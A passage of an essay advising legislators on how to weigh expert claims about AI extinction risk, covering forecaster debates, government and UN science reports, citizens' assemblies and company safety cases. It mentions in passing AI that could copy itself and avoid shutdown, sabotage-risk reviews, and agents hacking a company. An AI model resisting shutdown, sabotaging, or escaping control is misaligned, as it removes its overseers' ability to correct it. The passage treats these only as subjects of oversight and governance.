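Allowing for error hardly changes the middle estimate but changes the extreme ones a lot. The sceptics' estimate of the risk becomes five times as large. Yampolskiy's estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding doom rises from one in ten thousand to nearly one in ten.

The answer still depends on the risk if the argument is flawed, which is hard to estimate. A sceptic who put that risk at 0.5 per cent instead of 5 would only have to raise an overall estimate of 0.12 per cent to 0.16. The formula can also count the same doubt twice, because a forecaster who says 0.12 per cent may already have allowed for being mistaken. A safety report about a collider, by contrast, calculates a risk from physical theory and leaves out the chance that the theory is wrong. The legislator should ask whether an estimate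 already includes the chance of error before she corrects it.

### Five methods for AI

People have begun to examine claims about AI through debates between forecasters, scientific reports for governments, and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, often selected by lottery, hear evidence and make recommendations. Companies have also started to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

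| Method | What it mainly checks | Who chooses the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Structured debate | Reasoning | The researchers who organise it |
| International AI Safety Report | Facts | The chair, with advisers nominated by governments |
| United Nations scientific panel | Facts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Citizens' assembly | Values | Usually the organisers |
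| Safety case with outside testers | Facts and reasoning | Usually the company |

None of these methods mainly checks for conflicts of interest, although members of the United Nations panel must declare theirs. Sullivan dealt with them by choosing people with no stake in the research. That is harder with AI, because almost everyone who understands the most capable models has worked for a company, a campaign or a donor with a position on the danger.

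### Making the two sides argue

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its debate between 22 worried and sceptical participants to find out why the two camps still disagreed so much after its 2022 tournament. It asked them to look for questions that would have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger AI poses before 2100. It published the results in 2024.

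The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that participants found few questions whose answers would do much to narrow their disagreement. One of the best asked whether an independent testing organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. If the participants correctly predicted how their views would change, even dramatic news of this kind would leave most of the disagreement in place.

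The debate did better at showing where the two sides disagreed. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or very low satisfaction with life, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 29. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this agreement. The sceptics thought advanced AI could do serious harm, but mostly doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century. If they are right, governments have much longer to learn how to control it, so the legislator should ask witnesses for a date as well as a probability.

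People in a debate like this can expose bad arguments, but they can't establish facts that neither side knows. The institute also selected people because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show how common either opinion is. All the worried participants were specialists and most of the sceptics were general forecasters, so it's hard to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of already being worried. A debate between worried and unworried safety researchers would be a better test, if enough unworried ones would take part.

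### Reports for governments

A legislator can use the International AI Safety Report to check whether a witness has described the evidence fairly. If a witness claims that current AI could already escape human control, the legislator can compare that claim with the 2026 edition's finding that it could not. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and an advisory panel includes nominees from around 30 countries. The report summarises published research and does not recommend policies.

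The report is less helpful about the future. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it not very likely but serious enough to deserve attention. This summary is honest, but it doesn't settle the disagreement for the legislator. Bengio's role may also bother sceptics, since he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He does not write the report alone, and critics can check its references, but adding a co-chair known for doubting the danger would make the report harder to dismiss.

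The report is also bound to lag behind events. The 2026 edition came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Short updates between editions can help, but the writers still rely mostly on what companies and researchers choose to publish.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and no more than two may come from the same country or institution. They must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. The panel gives countries without large AI companies more say in whose expertise counts, which matters because extinction would kill their citizens too.

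The panel is too new to judge its accuracy. It isn't allowed to examine military uses of AI, even though an arms race is one way governments might fail to contain a dangerous system. It also can't make companies hand over evidence, and the United States, where many of the most important companies are based, voted against appointing the panel's members. Both bodies would be more useful to outsiders if they published each member's probabilities and reasons along with the agreed text. Readers could then see whether a reported disagreement was an even split or one member dissenting from the rest.

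### Asking citizens

In 2019, researchers in England ran two citizens' juries on whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions if this makes them less accurate. Engineers could not make that choice for everyone. The 36 jurors generally preferred accuracy when AI diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to patients, but gave more weight to explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. In 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI. Citizens in both countries could discuss difficult choices about AI, but neither exercise was mainly about extinction.

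An assembly on extinction could decide how much risk is acceptable, but it should not try to vote on the probability. Ord and colleagues show how to express such a decision as a number. Suppose the assembly limits a project to 1,000 expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, the chance that the project kills everyone must then be no higher than one in eight million. A collider with a one in ten million risk would just pass, at 800 expected deaths, while a one in a million risk would mean 8,000 expected deaths and fail.

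Almost nobody in the AI debate claims the risk is as low as one in eight million, so an assembly that applied this limit would forbid the most advanced systems unless someone produced a much better argument for their safety. Members might prefer a looser limit if they expected AI to save millions of lives. They might also want to know how much stopping would reduce the danger if other countries continued, and experts could inform both discussions.

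Organisers have a lot of influence over an assembly because they write the question and usually invite the speakers. A group that hears only from people who expect superintelligence within five years may reach a different conclusion from one that also hears from Narayanan and Kapoor. The Cambridge board had some protection against this because it could ask Harvard and MIT for reports and, with Sullivan's approval, hire its own consultants. An assembly on AI should be able to call witnesses the organisers did not choose.

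Time is another limit. The Cambridge board studied one technique in one city for more than four months, while Belgium's panel had three weekends for all of AI policy. Governments can also ignore an assembly's advice, though this was much harder in Cambridge because the council had paused the research and was waiting for the board's answer.

### Opening the safety case

In industries such as nuclear power, a company may have to persuade a regulator that its plant is safe before operating it. The company writes a safety case, and the regulator looks for gaps. This puts the burden of proof on the people who know most about the system. For an AI model, the developer might argue that the model cannot carry out a dangerous plan, or that it could but the developer would detect and stop it.

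A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm that belief and ignored the chance that their argument was wrong, which is P(not A) in the formula.

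Outside reviewers can help check experts' claims about AI risk. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. The testing organisation METR reviewed a fuller version than the one released to the public. It agreed with the overall conclusion but not with all of the arguments, and it published its reasons. Legislators who can't assess the model themselves can read those reasons to see which steps a well-informed outsider found weak.

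Anthropic chose its reviewer, METR, which has close ties to the rest of the safety field. A second review by specialists in fraud or aircraft safety, or by a known sceptic of AI risk, would be more likely to catch a mistake shared across the field. Reviewers would also need access to the model and the failed tests as well as the finished argument, because a company can make a weak case look strong by leaving out what went wrong. Where secrecy is justified, the public can't repeat the check.

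Even a thorough review applies mainly to the current model. If a company argues that a model is safe because it cannot plan a long attack, that argument will not apply to a later model that can. The company would then need a different argument, perhaps based on monitoring, and outsiders would have to start their review again. With several new models a year, outsiders may not finish one review before the next model arrives.

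The reviewers also need someone with the power to act on their findings. METR could publish its objections, but it could not have stopped Anthropic from using the model. The health commissioner in Cambridge, by contrast, could close the laboratory.
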